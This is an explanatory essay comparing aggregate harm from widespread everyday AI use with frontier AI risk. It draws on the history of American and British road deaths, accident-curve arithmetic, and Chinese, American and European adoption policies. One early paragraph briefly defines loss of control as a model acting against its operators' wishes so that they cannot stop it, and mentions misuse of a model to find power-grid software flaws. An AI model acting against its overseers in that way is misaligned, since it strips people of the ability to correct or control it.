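# Harm from the mass use of ordinary AI compared with frontier AI risk: what the history of road deaths shows

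## What are the two kinds of risk, and what does it mean to put diffusion first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in two ways. A very capable system might cause a catastrophe, or help somebody to cause one. Ordinary systems used by billions of people might cause a very large number of small harms, most of them unknown outside a family or a firm. Much AI safety work concentrates on catastrophe, while many governments want ordinary AI in every office, school and clinic soon. Motor vehicles are an obvious precedent for harm through mass use. Cars killed people one or a few at a time, and yearly deaths rose for decades as driving spread before they fell. Asking whether AI will follow a similar path requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

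### Frontier risk and aggregate harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Mid-capability AI means less capable systems that are cheap and useful enough for millions of people or firms to use, such as a phone's assistant or a bank's customer service chatbot. Both terms are relative, since a model that led the field a couple of years ago may now run a free app.

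Frontier risk is the chance of a catastrophe caused by the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means someone uses the model for a harmful purpose. For example, a few people with little training could use a leading model to find holes in the software of a power grid, then black out a country for weeks. Loss of control means the model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

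Aggregate harm is the sum of many separate harms, most of them small on a social scale, across all uses of a technology. One such harm occurs when a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, gets a wrong dose, and spends the night in an emergency department. A frontier model with a hundred million users will also give some wrong doses, and those errors count as aggregate harm because the distinction is between kinds of harm, not kinds of model.

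Aggregate harm breaks down into three factors:

$$\text{aggregate harm} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{average severity}$$

Exposure is how much people use the technology, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, such as deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Average severity is how bad a typical event is, measured in money, injuries or another suitable unit. The equation is true by definition, so it explains nothing on its own, but it helps separate three quantities that people confuse when they call a technology "safe".

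In a hypothetical case, an assistant gives one seriously wrong answer in every million uses. A person who asks it ten questions a day would wait about 274 years, on average, to get one, so every individual user could reasonably call it reliable. A developer who tried 10,000 typical questions before release would have roughly a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. But if the public uses the assistant a billion times a day, the fault occurs 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. If each occurrence costs somebody $200 in money and lost time, the total is $73 million a year. If one in a thousand puts somebody in hospital, there are 365 admissions a year.

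A billion daily uses is realistic. China's AI-native apps, which are built around AI from the start, had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, according to QuestMobile, an analytics firm cited in TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). The average user opened them 92.7 times a month, which comes to about 1.5 billion uses a day in one country. That total excludes the AI that phone makers build into their devices, which QuestMobile counted separately.

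The identity also shows how a technology can become safer per use but more harmful in total. If developers halve the fault rate while use triples, total harm rises by half. The number of people using those Chinese apps grew by 85.4 percent in a year. If use per person stayed the same, the harm rate or the severity would have had to fall by about 46 percent to keep total harm constant. Total harm follows an accident curve, rising and later falling as a technology spreads, when exposure at first grows faster than safety improves and the improvement later overtakes it.

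The arithmetic leaves out timing. A thousand wrong answers give the same product whether they are spread over a day or arrive in the same minute, but hospitals, courts and insurers cope with the two cases very differently. Correlated failure, in which the same fault appears in many places at once because they share a model or supplier, makes the second case more likely. The arithmetic also leaves out frontier risk. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so anyone who puts a number on that risk has to reason from models, tests and analogies.

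### China's "AI Plus" opinions

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy and society after its invention. A diffusion-first strategy ranks wide and early adoption of AI above leading in the most capable models. The main example is China. On 26 August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, released *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI Plus opinions. The plan names six fields for AI to enter: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its targets for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

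The opinions set these targets for devices and agents, or "AI devices, agents, and applications" in the wording of *China's next five-year bet* by MERICS, a German institute for the study of China. Some press reports turned the targets into shares of the population. CADE's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption*, for instance, gives the 2027 target as 70 percent of the population using AI, or nearly a billion people. The State Council's examples of smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, home devices, wearables and robots. People replacing their phones could meet a good part of such a target. Manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026, according to an official count in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

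Nobody outside the government seems to know what the percentages are percentages of. In *Intelligent everything*, the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research body, reports finding no guidance on how officials would measure penetration. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked a number of people, including some Chinese people with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the rates cover the six fields or the whole economy, and their answers varied. He concludes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the targets are "more gestural than actual".

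In Sheehan's view, such a plan works through the gesture itself. The top leadership announces that a technology matters, and ministries, mayors, university presidents and investors compete to be seen acting on it. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a police bureau in Beijing bought person-tracking software for its cameras. Many of these projects waste money, he thinks, but enough of them can still speed up a general-purpose technology. Officials throughout the country therefore have a career reason to raise exposure, which matters more for aggregate harm than the percentages do.

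The State Council's guidance on safety is short and fairly specific. Item 14, the last of the supporting measures, calls for preventing risks from black-box models, hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and algorithmic bias. It asks for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for management graded by category of risk. Elsewhere the Council asks for medical uses to be promoted "in an orderly fashion", for assessments of the risk to employment, and for better "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in the management of applications. The Council set a percentage and a date for adoption but not for the harm rate. Its opinions contain no plan to count harmful events, although a monitoring system could in time produce such a count.

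Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes the regulatory style behind this in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan China adopted in March 2026. Under "trigger-based regulation", one of the methods the plan endorses, officials let a technology spread and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. Zhang adds that they often wait until the problems are highly visible and politically salient. Small, scattered harms are slow to reach that point.

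Chinese policy can fairly be said to put diffusion first, but diffusion is not its only aim. Sheehan observes that the AI Plus opinions do not cite artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work, as the source of the changes they promise, and that they give little space to frontier development. He concedes that a secret frontier programme is possible. The five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, against six in its 2021 predecessor, and most of this concerns application. But the draft also had China "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as Xinhua reported in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

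Progress is hard to judge because the official figures differ. At the start of December 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, put AI penetration in "key industries" above 80 percent. Xinhua's report of the figure, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), gives no definition. In the same week, an industry ministry official put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent, according to Global Times. The two agencies are clearly measuring different things. The ministry's figure is the better guide because it at least refers to an identifiable group of firms.

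### The United States and the European Union

American policy pursues both aims at once. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has headings on faster adoption in government and in the defence department. For industry, CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes the plan's proposals for regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out products under relaxed rules, and "AI Centers of Excellence", where companies test tools and commit to sharing the results. The administration wants a "try-first" culture across industry, including regulated industries, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *White House unveils AI strategy with healthcare focus* reports that the plan criticises health care in particular as "especially slow to adopt" and attributes this to complex regulation, mistrust and unclear governance.

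The federal government has applied the advice to itself. In April 2025 its budget office revised the rules for agencies, and officials quoted in the White House announcement (2025) blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the slow pace until then. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that the government's property and purchasing agency opened USAi, a managed platform where agencies can try generative AI, in August 2025. By the end of 2025, the 29 agencies that had published their inventories listed 2,987 active uses of AI, up from 1,684 a year earlier.

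In *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress for grants, tax incentives and technical help to get small businesses to adopt AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists sandboxes and access to federal datasets among the further requests. The White House also asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers. So the administration leaves frontier risk to security agencies, while its approach to mass use is mostly to remove obstacles to adoption.

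Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing for DigiChina, thinks the American and Chinese plans are more alike than their reputations suggest. Both governments want to speed up both development and diffusion, and both favour openly released models despite the safety risks. The biggest difference is that the Chinese state funds and organises, while the American state mainly deregulates.

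The European Union promotes the adoption of AI while restricting some of the same uses by law. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 urges firms and public bodies to consider AI as a possible solution when making strategic decisions, while taking careful account of the risks. It directs about €1 billion towards uptake in sectors such as health, energy and manufacturing. The AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone many of those requirements, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Europe started out more cautious than the other two, but its policy is also moving towards faster adoption.

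### Why rank adoption above invention?

The best-known scholarly argument for putting diffusion first comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, shift the balance between nations. They improve for decades, are used in almost every industry, and pay off only after firms have reorganised around them. He therefore thinks the older view, that a country rises by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits while its lead lasts, focuses on the wrong stage. Inventions cross borders within a few years, but the ability to use them across a whole economy does not, because it depends on large numbers of ordinarily competent engineers and on the institutions that train them.

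Ding draws his evidence from history. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, yet the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacture through American industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. American firms then spread computing more widely through the rest of the economy, and Japan fell behind. The sample is small, and Japan's stagnation had other causes, including a banking crisis. Still, the cases count against the idea that the country that invents first comes out ahead.

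Ding's theory concerns growth and power and does not address harm. A government that accepts it has a reason to raise exposure but cannot use it to predict how the harm rate will change. The government also has little reason to hurry. If the benefits arrive over decades, spending a year or two on testing in hospitals should reduce national power only slightly, unless early users build up skills that late users can never match.

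Ding has also argued that China suffers from a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Sheehan disagrees, saying that China did very well at diffusion for about twenty years. But he is pessimistic about the present because the old method needed local governments with money and confident investors. Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. He also expects building AI into a factory's workflow to be far harder than putting a noodle shop on a payment app was. Consumers have since adopted AI faster than his doubts about industry would suggest. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, up 25.2 percentage points in one year, as Xinhua reported in *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The 30 percent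 figure for manufacturers fits his expectation better.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also make diffusion central, for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can and should stay in control of it and its effects will take decades to arrive. They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings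 and the work around it, nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

They argue that the limits on diffusion are tightest where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work with colleagues, they gathered about 50 applications in which institutions use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as forecasts of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern AI methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting a diagnosis from the treatment.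 Regulation slows diffusion further, and they predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their case for slow impact holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they complain about readers who adopted their view after the model GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product's release is poor evidence either way. By the same reasoning, a brilliant new model would not refute their view, though figures on AI use might.

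AI use is broad but rather shallow. In the United States, 62 percent of adults reported using generative AI in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Nearly 90 percent of those users use it every week but only about a quarter use it every day, so roughly one adult in six is a daily user. Firms are well behind individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18 percent of firms use AI in at least one function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share reaches 50 to 60 percent. Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three functions or fewer. When researchers asked executives in seven countries in mid-2026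 about the next three years, on balance only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports.

The essay looks weaker on the raw speed of adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered such comparisons by arguing that one should count hours of use, because a computer cost a great deal and a chatbot costs little or nothing. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Counting hours is a good way to judge effects on productivity, but it is less suited to harm, since somebody who asks one medical question a month can still get a wrong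 answer.

Their claim about safety-critical areas matters most here, but the surveys do not test it, because they count users and business functions without considering what is at stake in each use. The indirect evidence is mixed. The American government's complaint about health care supports the claim, even though the officials making the complaint wish the claim were false. The slow spread of driverless taxis also supports it. They have been in development for about two decades, and by March 2026 they operated in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, by Zhang's count for DigiChina. On the other side, US federal agencies marked hundreds of their AI uses at the end of 2025 as "high impact", a label for systems that serve as the main basis for significant decisions.

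The brakes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe act on institutions, such as a hospital that must validate a tool or an airline that must satisfy its regulator. They don't apply to the parent with the feverish child, who can use a general chatbot for a high-stakes decision without any organisation having adopted it for that purpose. No survey of firms would record that use. Some of the brakes also depend on policy, which has changed since the essay appeared. At the time, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush to adopt AI haphazardly and urged the safety community to keep up the pressure on governments. The AI Plus opinions and the American plan, with its "try-first" culture for regulated industries, both came out within the next few months.

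Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is a normal technology, the harms that deserve most attention are the widespread ones that fall short of catastrophe. These include entrenched discrimination, lost jobs, mass surveillance and the decay of public trust. Only some of these harms fit the identity, because the decay of trust does not come in countable events. Wrong doses and wrongful refusals of credit can be counted, as road deaths were. Cars spread quickly because people wanted them, and Narayanan and Kapoor remark that for the first few decades nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. The comparison with cars therefore raises two questions about AI. Will its aggregate harm rise and later fall as exposure grows? And would experience of use be enough to bring the harm down, or would new institutions have to be built first?

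## How did road deaths rise and then fall?

American road deaths rose and later fell, but the date of the peak depends on the measure. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), runs from 1900, when 36 people died, to 2024, when 39,254 did. Deaths per mile driven peaked before the First World War, deaths per person in 1937, and total deaths in 1972. The selection below adds deaths per person and an early estimate for 2025 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

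| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 | 1.3 |
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 | 12.2 |
| 1937 | 270 | 37,819 | 14.00 | 29.4 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 | 19.8 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 | 25.9 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 | 26.5 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 | 10.3 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 | 13.0 |
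| 2025 (estimate) | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 | 10.7 |

The earliest death rates per mile are uncertain. FHWA's figures show the rate doubling between 1904 and 1909, but according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated national mileage until 1923. The earlier mileages must therefore be later reconstructions, and the 1909 peak may be an artefact of them. Even for 1923, the Council gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles and FHWA gives 21.02. The decline since then is far too large for such discrepancies to matter. Its main interruption before recent times came between 1961 and 1966, when the rate rose by 12 percent and travel by 26 percent, so deaths rose by 40 percent.

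Deaths per person peaked in 1937, long before total deaths peaked in 1972, partly because the population grew from 129 million to 210 million in between. The National Safety Council puts the 1937 rate at 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people, using a slightly higher count of deaths. Miles driven per person nearly tripled between those years, from about 2,100 to 6,000. The risk of death per mile fell by a slightly larger factor, so the average American was a little less likely to die on the road in 1972 than in 1937.

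Many accounts give the 1972 total as 54,589 instead of 55,600. The lower figure probably leaves out people who died more than 30 days after the crash, whom the highway agency's table excludes only from 1976. Deaths peaked in 1972 on either count, but they had not risen steadily. They fell by 40 percent between 1941 and 1943, when wartime restrictions cut driving by 38 percent and the risk per mile hardly changed. In 1949 deaths were 20 percent below their 1937 level even though Americans were driving 57 percent more. Annual deaths then rose by more than 25,000 between 1949 and 1972, although an observer in 1949 could reasonably have concluded that the worst was over.

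### The condition for a fall in total harm

For deaths, the severity term in the identity is fixed, since each death counts as one. Deaths are therefore miles driven multiplied by deaths per mile. Suppose that in one year travel grows by a fraction $g$ and the death rate per mile falls by a fraction $d$. Total deaths change by a factor of $(1+g)(1-d)$, and they fall only if

$$(1+g)(1-d) < 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d > \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

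When the changes are small, total harm falls roughly when the harm rate falls faster than exposure grows. If travel grows by 5 percent, the rate must fall by more than 4.8 percent. The same formula gives the 46 percent quoted earlier for Chinese AI apps.

Between 1921 and 1972, road travel in the United States grew 23-fold while the death rate per mile fell by a factor of 5.5, so deaths rose about fourfold. From 1972 to 2014, travel grew 2.4-fold and the death rate per mile fell by a factor of about four, so deaths fell by 41 percent.

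On average, the death rate per mile fell by 3.3 percent a year both before and after the 1972 peak, while the growth of travel slowed from 6.3 percent a year to 2.1 percent. If travel had kept growing at its earlier pace, deaths would have risen by nearly 3 percent a year despite the same improvement in safety. In this narrow arithmetical sense, total deaths began to fall because Americans had less scope to increase their driving. A person can drive only one car at a time, and by 1972 there were already as many licensed drivers as registered vehicles.

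The averages don't rule out an effect from safety policy. From 1961 to 1972 the rate fell by only 1 percent a year, and it might have kept stagnating without the measures that followed, including those under the vehicle safety act of 1966. A steady percentage improvement may also be harder to sustain once the easy gains are gone. But when growth in use slows, total deaths can start to fall even if safety keeps improving at the same pace.

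### The rise after 2014

American road deaths then stopped falling and rose by 32 percent between 2014 and 2021, when 43,230 people died. The distance driven grew by less than 4 percent over the same period, so almost all of the increase came from a higher death rate per mile. This was clearest in 2020, during the pandemic, when Americans drove 11 percent less than in 2019 but road deaths rose by 7 percent.

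Deaths have since come down again. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 36,640, after 15 consecutive quarters of year-over-year declines. The rate per mile is almost back to its 2014 low, but the total is still 12 percent higher than in 2014, mostly because people drive more. The improvement has continued. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles.

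The setback was worse for pedestrians than for people inside vehicles. NHTSA figures show that between 2014 and 2024, deaths rose by 10 percent among people inside vehicles and by 44 percent among pedestrians, from 4,910 to 7,080. Pedestrians get no protection from the airbags in the cars that hit them. An average harm rate can hide this kind of difference between people who use a technology and people who are merely near it.

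### Britain and the world

British deaths followed a similar course but ended up much lower. According to Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025), between 5,000 and 7,000 people died each year in the 1920s and 1930s. Deaths rose early in the Second World War because blackout rules banned streetlights and headlights. After the war they climbed to a peak in 1966. Between 1950 and 1966, miles driven more than doubled while deaths rose by just over 50 percent, so deaths per mile fell even as the total grew, as in the United States.

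About 1,700 people a year now die on British roads, and the death rate per mile has fallen 22-fold since 1950. At the 1950 rate, about 37,000 people a year would die in today's traffic. In 1950 the British rate was about 50% higher than the American one, at 11.1 deaths per 100 million miles against 7.2. By 2023 the British rate had fallen to about 0.5 and the American rate to 1.26. Both countries were rich throughout and had access to much the same cars and medicine. Part of the gap may come from differences in where and how people travel, but wealth and time alone evidently do not determine how far the rate falls.

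It is unclear whether road deaths have peaked worldwide. Around 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. Our World in Data estimates that just under 200,000 would die each year if every country had the death rate of Britain, Sweden or Norway.

### Does the curve come about by itself?

Researchers have looked for a general law behind these national histories. The best-known early attempt is by the British statistician R. J. Smeed, whom Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, credit with publicising the fact that deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles per person increase. Smeed's law, which he published in 1949 using figures for 1938 from about 20 countries, is

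$$\frac{D}{N} = 0.0003\left(\frac{N}{P}\right)^{-2/3},$$

where $D$ is yearly road deaths, $N$ the number of vehicles and $P$ the population. If vehicles per person increase eightfold, deaths per vehicle fall by three quarters. Multiplying both sides by $N/P$ gives deaths per person:

$$\frac{D}{P} = 0.0003\left(\frac{N}{P}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Under Smeed's law, deaths per person keep rising, though ever more slowly, for as long as people keep buying vehicles, even as deaths per vehicle fall. The law therefore describes only the rising half of an accident curve.

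The formula predicted American road deaths well for more than twenty years. From vehicle registrations and population, it gives about 31,300 deaths for 1950, when 33,186 people died, and about 52,100 for 1972, when 55,600 died. But for 2014 it gives about 89,300, which is 2.7 times the true number. A researcher in 1972 would have had good reason to believe that deaths would keep rising, but they soon stopped. The formula had no term for anything people might do about crashes, so its past accuracy didn't guarantee that it would stay accurate once they did something different.

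The economists Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper used much more data and found the complete curve, with deaths per person rising and then falling as incomes grew. Their 2005 article covers 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They related the logarithm of deaths per person to the logarithm of income per head and gave each country its own baseline, so their estimates reflect changes within countries rather than differences between countries such as Greece and Indonesia. This method also removes the effect of under-recording, provided that each country misses a constant share of its road deaths.

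In the preferred version of the model, road deaths per person rise with income up to about $8,600 a head and then fall. That is roughly Denmark's income per person in 1965, measured in 1985 international dollars, which adjust for what money buys in each country. The location of the peak is uncertain, with the model's eight versions putting it anywhere from $4,825 to $10,784, depending on how they treat income and the passage of time.

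As in the American figures, the trend in deaths depends on whether use grows faster than safety improves. Vehicles per person keep rising with income, but more slowly as countries get rich, while deaths per vehicle fall steeply. At Indian baseline levels, for example, deaths per 100,000 vehicles in the model fall from 360 to 120 as income rises from $1,200 to $4,400. Somewhere between $7,000 and $9,000, deaths per vehicle begin to fall faster than ownership grows.

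Kopits and Cropper do not conclude from this shared pattern that economic growth is enough to solve the problem. Their income variable reflects whatever countries tend to buy or enact as they get richer, such as better roads, ambulances and traffic police. Their forecasts also assume that existing policies continue, and on that assumption India's deaths per person would not start to fall until 2042. Income leaves a good deal unexplained, since at a given income, deaths per person were rising over time in India and Latin America and falling in the rich countries.

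Their forecast of about 1.2 million deaths worldwide in 2020 was very close to the current estimate, and much closer than an earlier World Health Organization projection of 2.34 million. Some of this accuracy may be luck, since estimates of unrecorded deaths in poorer countries vary enormously.

In *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, Kopits and Cropper (2008) separated deaths among pedestrians and cyclists from deaths among vehicle occupants, using data from 32 mostly rich countries between 1963 and 2002. Between 1970 and 1999, pedestrian and cyclist deaths fell by more than 60 percent on average, but occupant deaths fell by only 21 percent. At the higher incomes in the sample, pedestrian deaths per person fell as income rose, while occupant deaths showed no significant relation to income. Some of the fall in pedestrian deaths had little to do with safety,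 because people who used to walk were now driving.

After adding other variables, the economists found that a smaller share of young people in the driving-age population, which no ministry had planned, could account for nearly 30 percent of the decline in occupant deaths per kilometre. They also found contributions from less alcohol abuse and better medical services, which they attribute to deliberate choices about resources. Even with all these variables in the model, a further fall of 4 percent a year in occupant deaths per kilometre remained unexplained. Better cars, new laws or gradual changes in how people drive could have contributed to it, so it does not show that progress was automatic.

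The American experience after 2014 is strong evidence that road deaths do not fall automatically as a country grows richer. Income per head was well past all the estimated turning points and still growing, yet deaths per person rose by more than a quarter in seven years. The cross-country curve describes the late twentieth century well, but it does not guarantee a further decline in any country.

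### Why more traffic can make each mile more dangerous

The decomposition into miles and deaths per mile treats the two as separate quantities. In the 2008 paper Kopits and Cropper set out a model, based on work by the economist Aaron Edlin, in which they are connected. For two vehicles to collide, both have to be in the same place at the same time, and both drivers have to fail to avoid the crash. Call the probability that vehicle $i$ is on the road $f_i$, the probability that its driver fails to avoid a crash $q_i$, and the number of places where a crash could happen $L$. Then

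$$P(i \text{ collides with } j) = \frac{f_i f_j\, q_i q_j}{L}.$$

A vehicle's chance of being on the road is proportional to the distance it covers in a year, so $f_i = \rho m_i$, where $m_i$ is that distance and $\rho$ is a constant. If all drivers are equally skilled, summing over every other vehicle gives vehicle $i$ a collision risk of $\rho^2 q^2 m_i M / L$, where $M$ is the total distance driven by all vehicles. A driver's risk therefore depends on how much other people drive. Summing again over all vehicles replaces $m_i$ with $M$, so collisions between vehicles grow with the square of total travel.

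Crashes involving a single vehicle, such as a car hitting a tree, need no second driver and grow only in proportion to $M$. With $e$ as the chance of an event that could cause such a crash, and $\lambda$ as the chance that an occupant dies in a crash, the model gives

$$\text{occupant deaths} = \left(\rho^2 q^2\,\frac{M^2}{L} + \rho q e\,\frac{M}{L}\right)\lambda.$$

Dividing by $M$ gives the death rate per mile, in which the term for two-vehicle crashes still contains $M$. If traffic doubles on the same roads, collisions between vehicles quadruple, so the risk of a collision per mile driven doubles. Pedestrian deaths depend on the distance driven multiplied by the distance walked, so their rate per mile driven does not rise with traffic, and it falls if people walk less.

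Between 1921 and 1972, American travel grew 23-fold while the length of the road network grew by only 20 percent. Under the model, if drivers, cars and roads had not changed, the risk of a two-vehicle crash per mile would have risen about 19-fold. The overall death rate per mile fell 5.5-fold. On this reading, safety improved by much more than the fall in the death rate, because the improvement also had to offset crowding.

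The model probably overstates the effect of crowding. It spreads vehicles evenly over the network and lets them meet at random, whereas real drivers slow down in heavy traffic and engineers put barriers between opposing lanes. More than half of fatal crashes in the United States involve only one vehicle, and deaths in these crashes would not rise with the square of the number of vehicles. The data only partly support a crowding effect. In 1965, a 10 percent larger vehicle fleet was associated with about 3.5 percent more occupant deaths per kilometre, but by 1995 the effect had vanished, which Kopits and Cropper attribute to safer vehicles. Still, the model gives reason not to assume that a harm rate measured when few people use a technology will hold when everybody does.

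### The dispute over deaths per mile

In the 35 years to 1972, American road deaths per mile driven fell by 68 percent and deaths per person fell by 10 percent, but total deaths rose by 47 percent. Critics of the country's road policy argue that deaths per mile became the official measure because it showed progress.

The numbers cannot prove this accusation about motive. Nor does the rate per mile always make the trend look better. It rose in the early 1960s, and in 2020 it rose by 21 percent while total deaths rose by only 7 percent. NHTSA also publishes deaths per person, per driver and per vehicle. But there is a real temptation to emphasize the more favorable measure. In April 2026 the agency issued a press release titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The rate per mile was close to a record low, but total deaths were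 not, since fewer people had died in 2019 and in every year from 2009 to 2015.

The best measure of road deaths depends on its purpose. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' advocacy group, calls raw death counts the "least useful" way to analyse trends in highway safety, because they ignore how much people drive. Deaths per mile is indeed the better measure for judging a car, a road or a driver. The magazine Planning (2017) suggests using deaths per mile as an indicator of traffic safety and deaths per person as one of public health. Campaigns to eliminate road deaths need the total, as does anyone asking whether a technology follows an accident curve, since the curve concerns total harm.

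A better objection to relying on deaths per mile is that the rate does not capture the benefit of driving less. Litman (2017), in *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm*, argues that safety policy should reduce people's exposure to risk as well as crash rates. If a town builds a tram line and its residents drive half as much at the same risk per mile, road deaths fall by half but deaths per mile stay the same.

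## Which institutions brought road deaths down?

Many things reduced road deaths at the same time, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributed. Counting crashes rather than deaths as the harmful events makes it easier to see what each institution does. The harm rate is then crashes per mile, and severity is the chance that a crash kills somebody. Driving tests affect the harm rate, and seat belts affect severity. Few American institutions have tried to reduce exposure, the distance people drive.

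### Drivers, roads and courts

The first American safety institutions dealt with drivers. Massachusetts and Missouri began to license them in 1903, although Missouri did not test them until 1952. Licensing lowers the crash rate if the state refuses bad drivers, and it cuts exposure slightly by keeping them off the road. States also wrote traffic codes, which let drivers predict what others will do, and from 1926 they could copy a national model. These rules spread slowly, at the same time as better cars and paved roads, so their separate effect is very hard to estimate.

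Road engineers can prevent crashes without changing how people drive. Motorways, for example, separate opposing traffic with a barrier and exclude pedestrians. British motorways had 1.2 deaths per billion miles in 2023, compared with 4.9 on urban roads and 6.5 on rural ones, according to Our World in Data. The United States began its own motorway network, the Interstate Highway System, in 1956. Better roads also let people drive further and faster, which offsets some of the safety gain. In the 32 countries that Kopits and Cropper studied, a 10 percent longer road network was associated with about 3.5 percent fewer occupant deaths per kilometre in 1965, but this effect had disappeared by the mid-1990s. They suggest that older roads were wearing out, or that drivers took more risks on improved ones.

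Manufacturers faced little legal pressure over design. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty of care to a man whose car wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Carmakers then had to answer for defects, but for another half century judges rarely asked whether a car without defects protected people in a crash. A federal appeals court did so in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), after a collision drove a steering shaft into a driver's head. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) points out that courts judge designs against industry practice. A company that omits a feature its competitors offer therefore runs a legal risk, but this kind of liability is better at spreading known protections than at producing new ones.

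Insurers influence drivers and manufacturers. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927. Insurers charge high premiums to groups that crash often, such as young men, which gives those groups a reason to drive less. In 1959 American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which later crashed new cars into barriers and published the results. The federal government began publishing its own crash-test results in 1979. Such tests reduce the severity of crashes if buyers prefer the cars that do well and manufacturers respond.

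Crash research gave the testers something to measure. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, wanted to know why some people live through violent impacts. In the 1950s his group at Cornell University collected police and medical reports on car crashes and found the same few causes of death recurring, such as people being thrown out when doors burst open. Much of the injury came from a second collision, between the person and the steering column, the dashboard or the road, so engineers could save lives even without preventing crashes.

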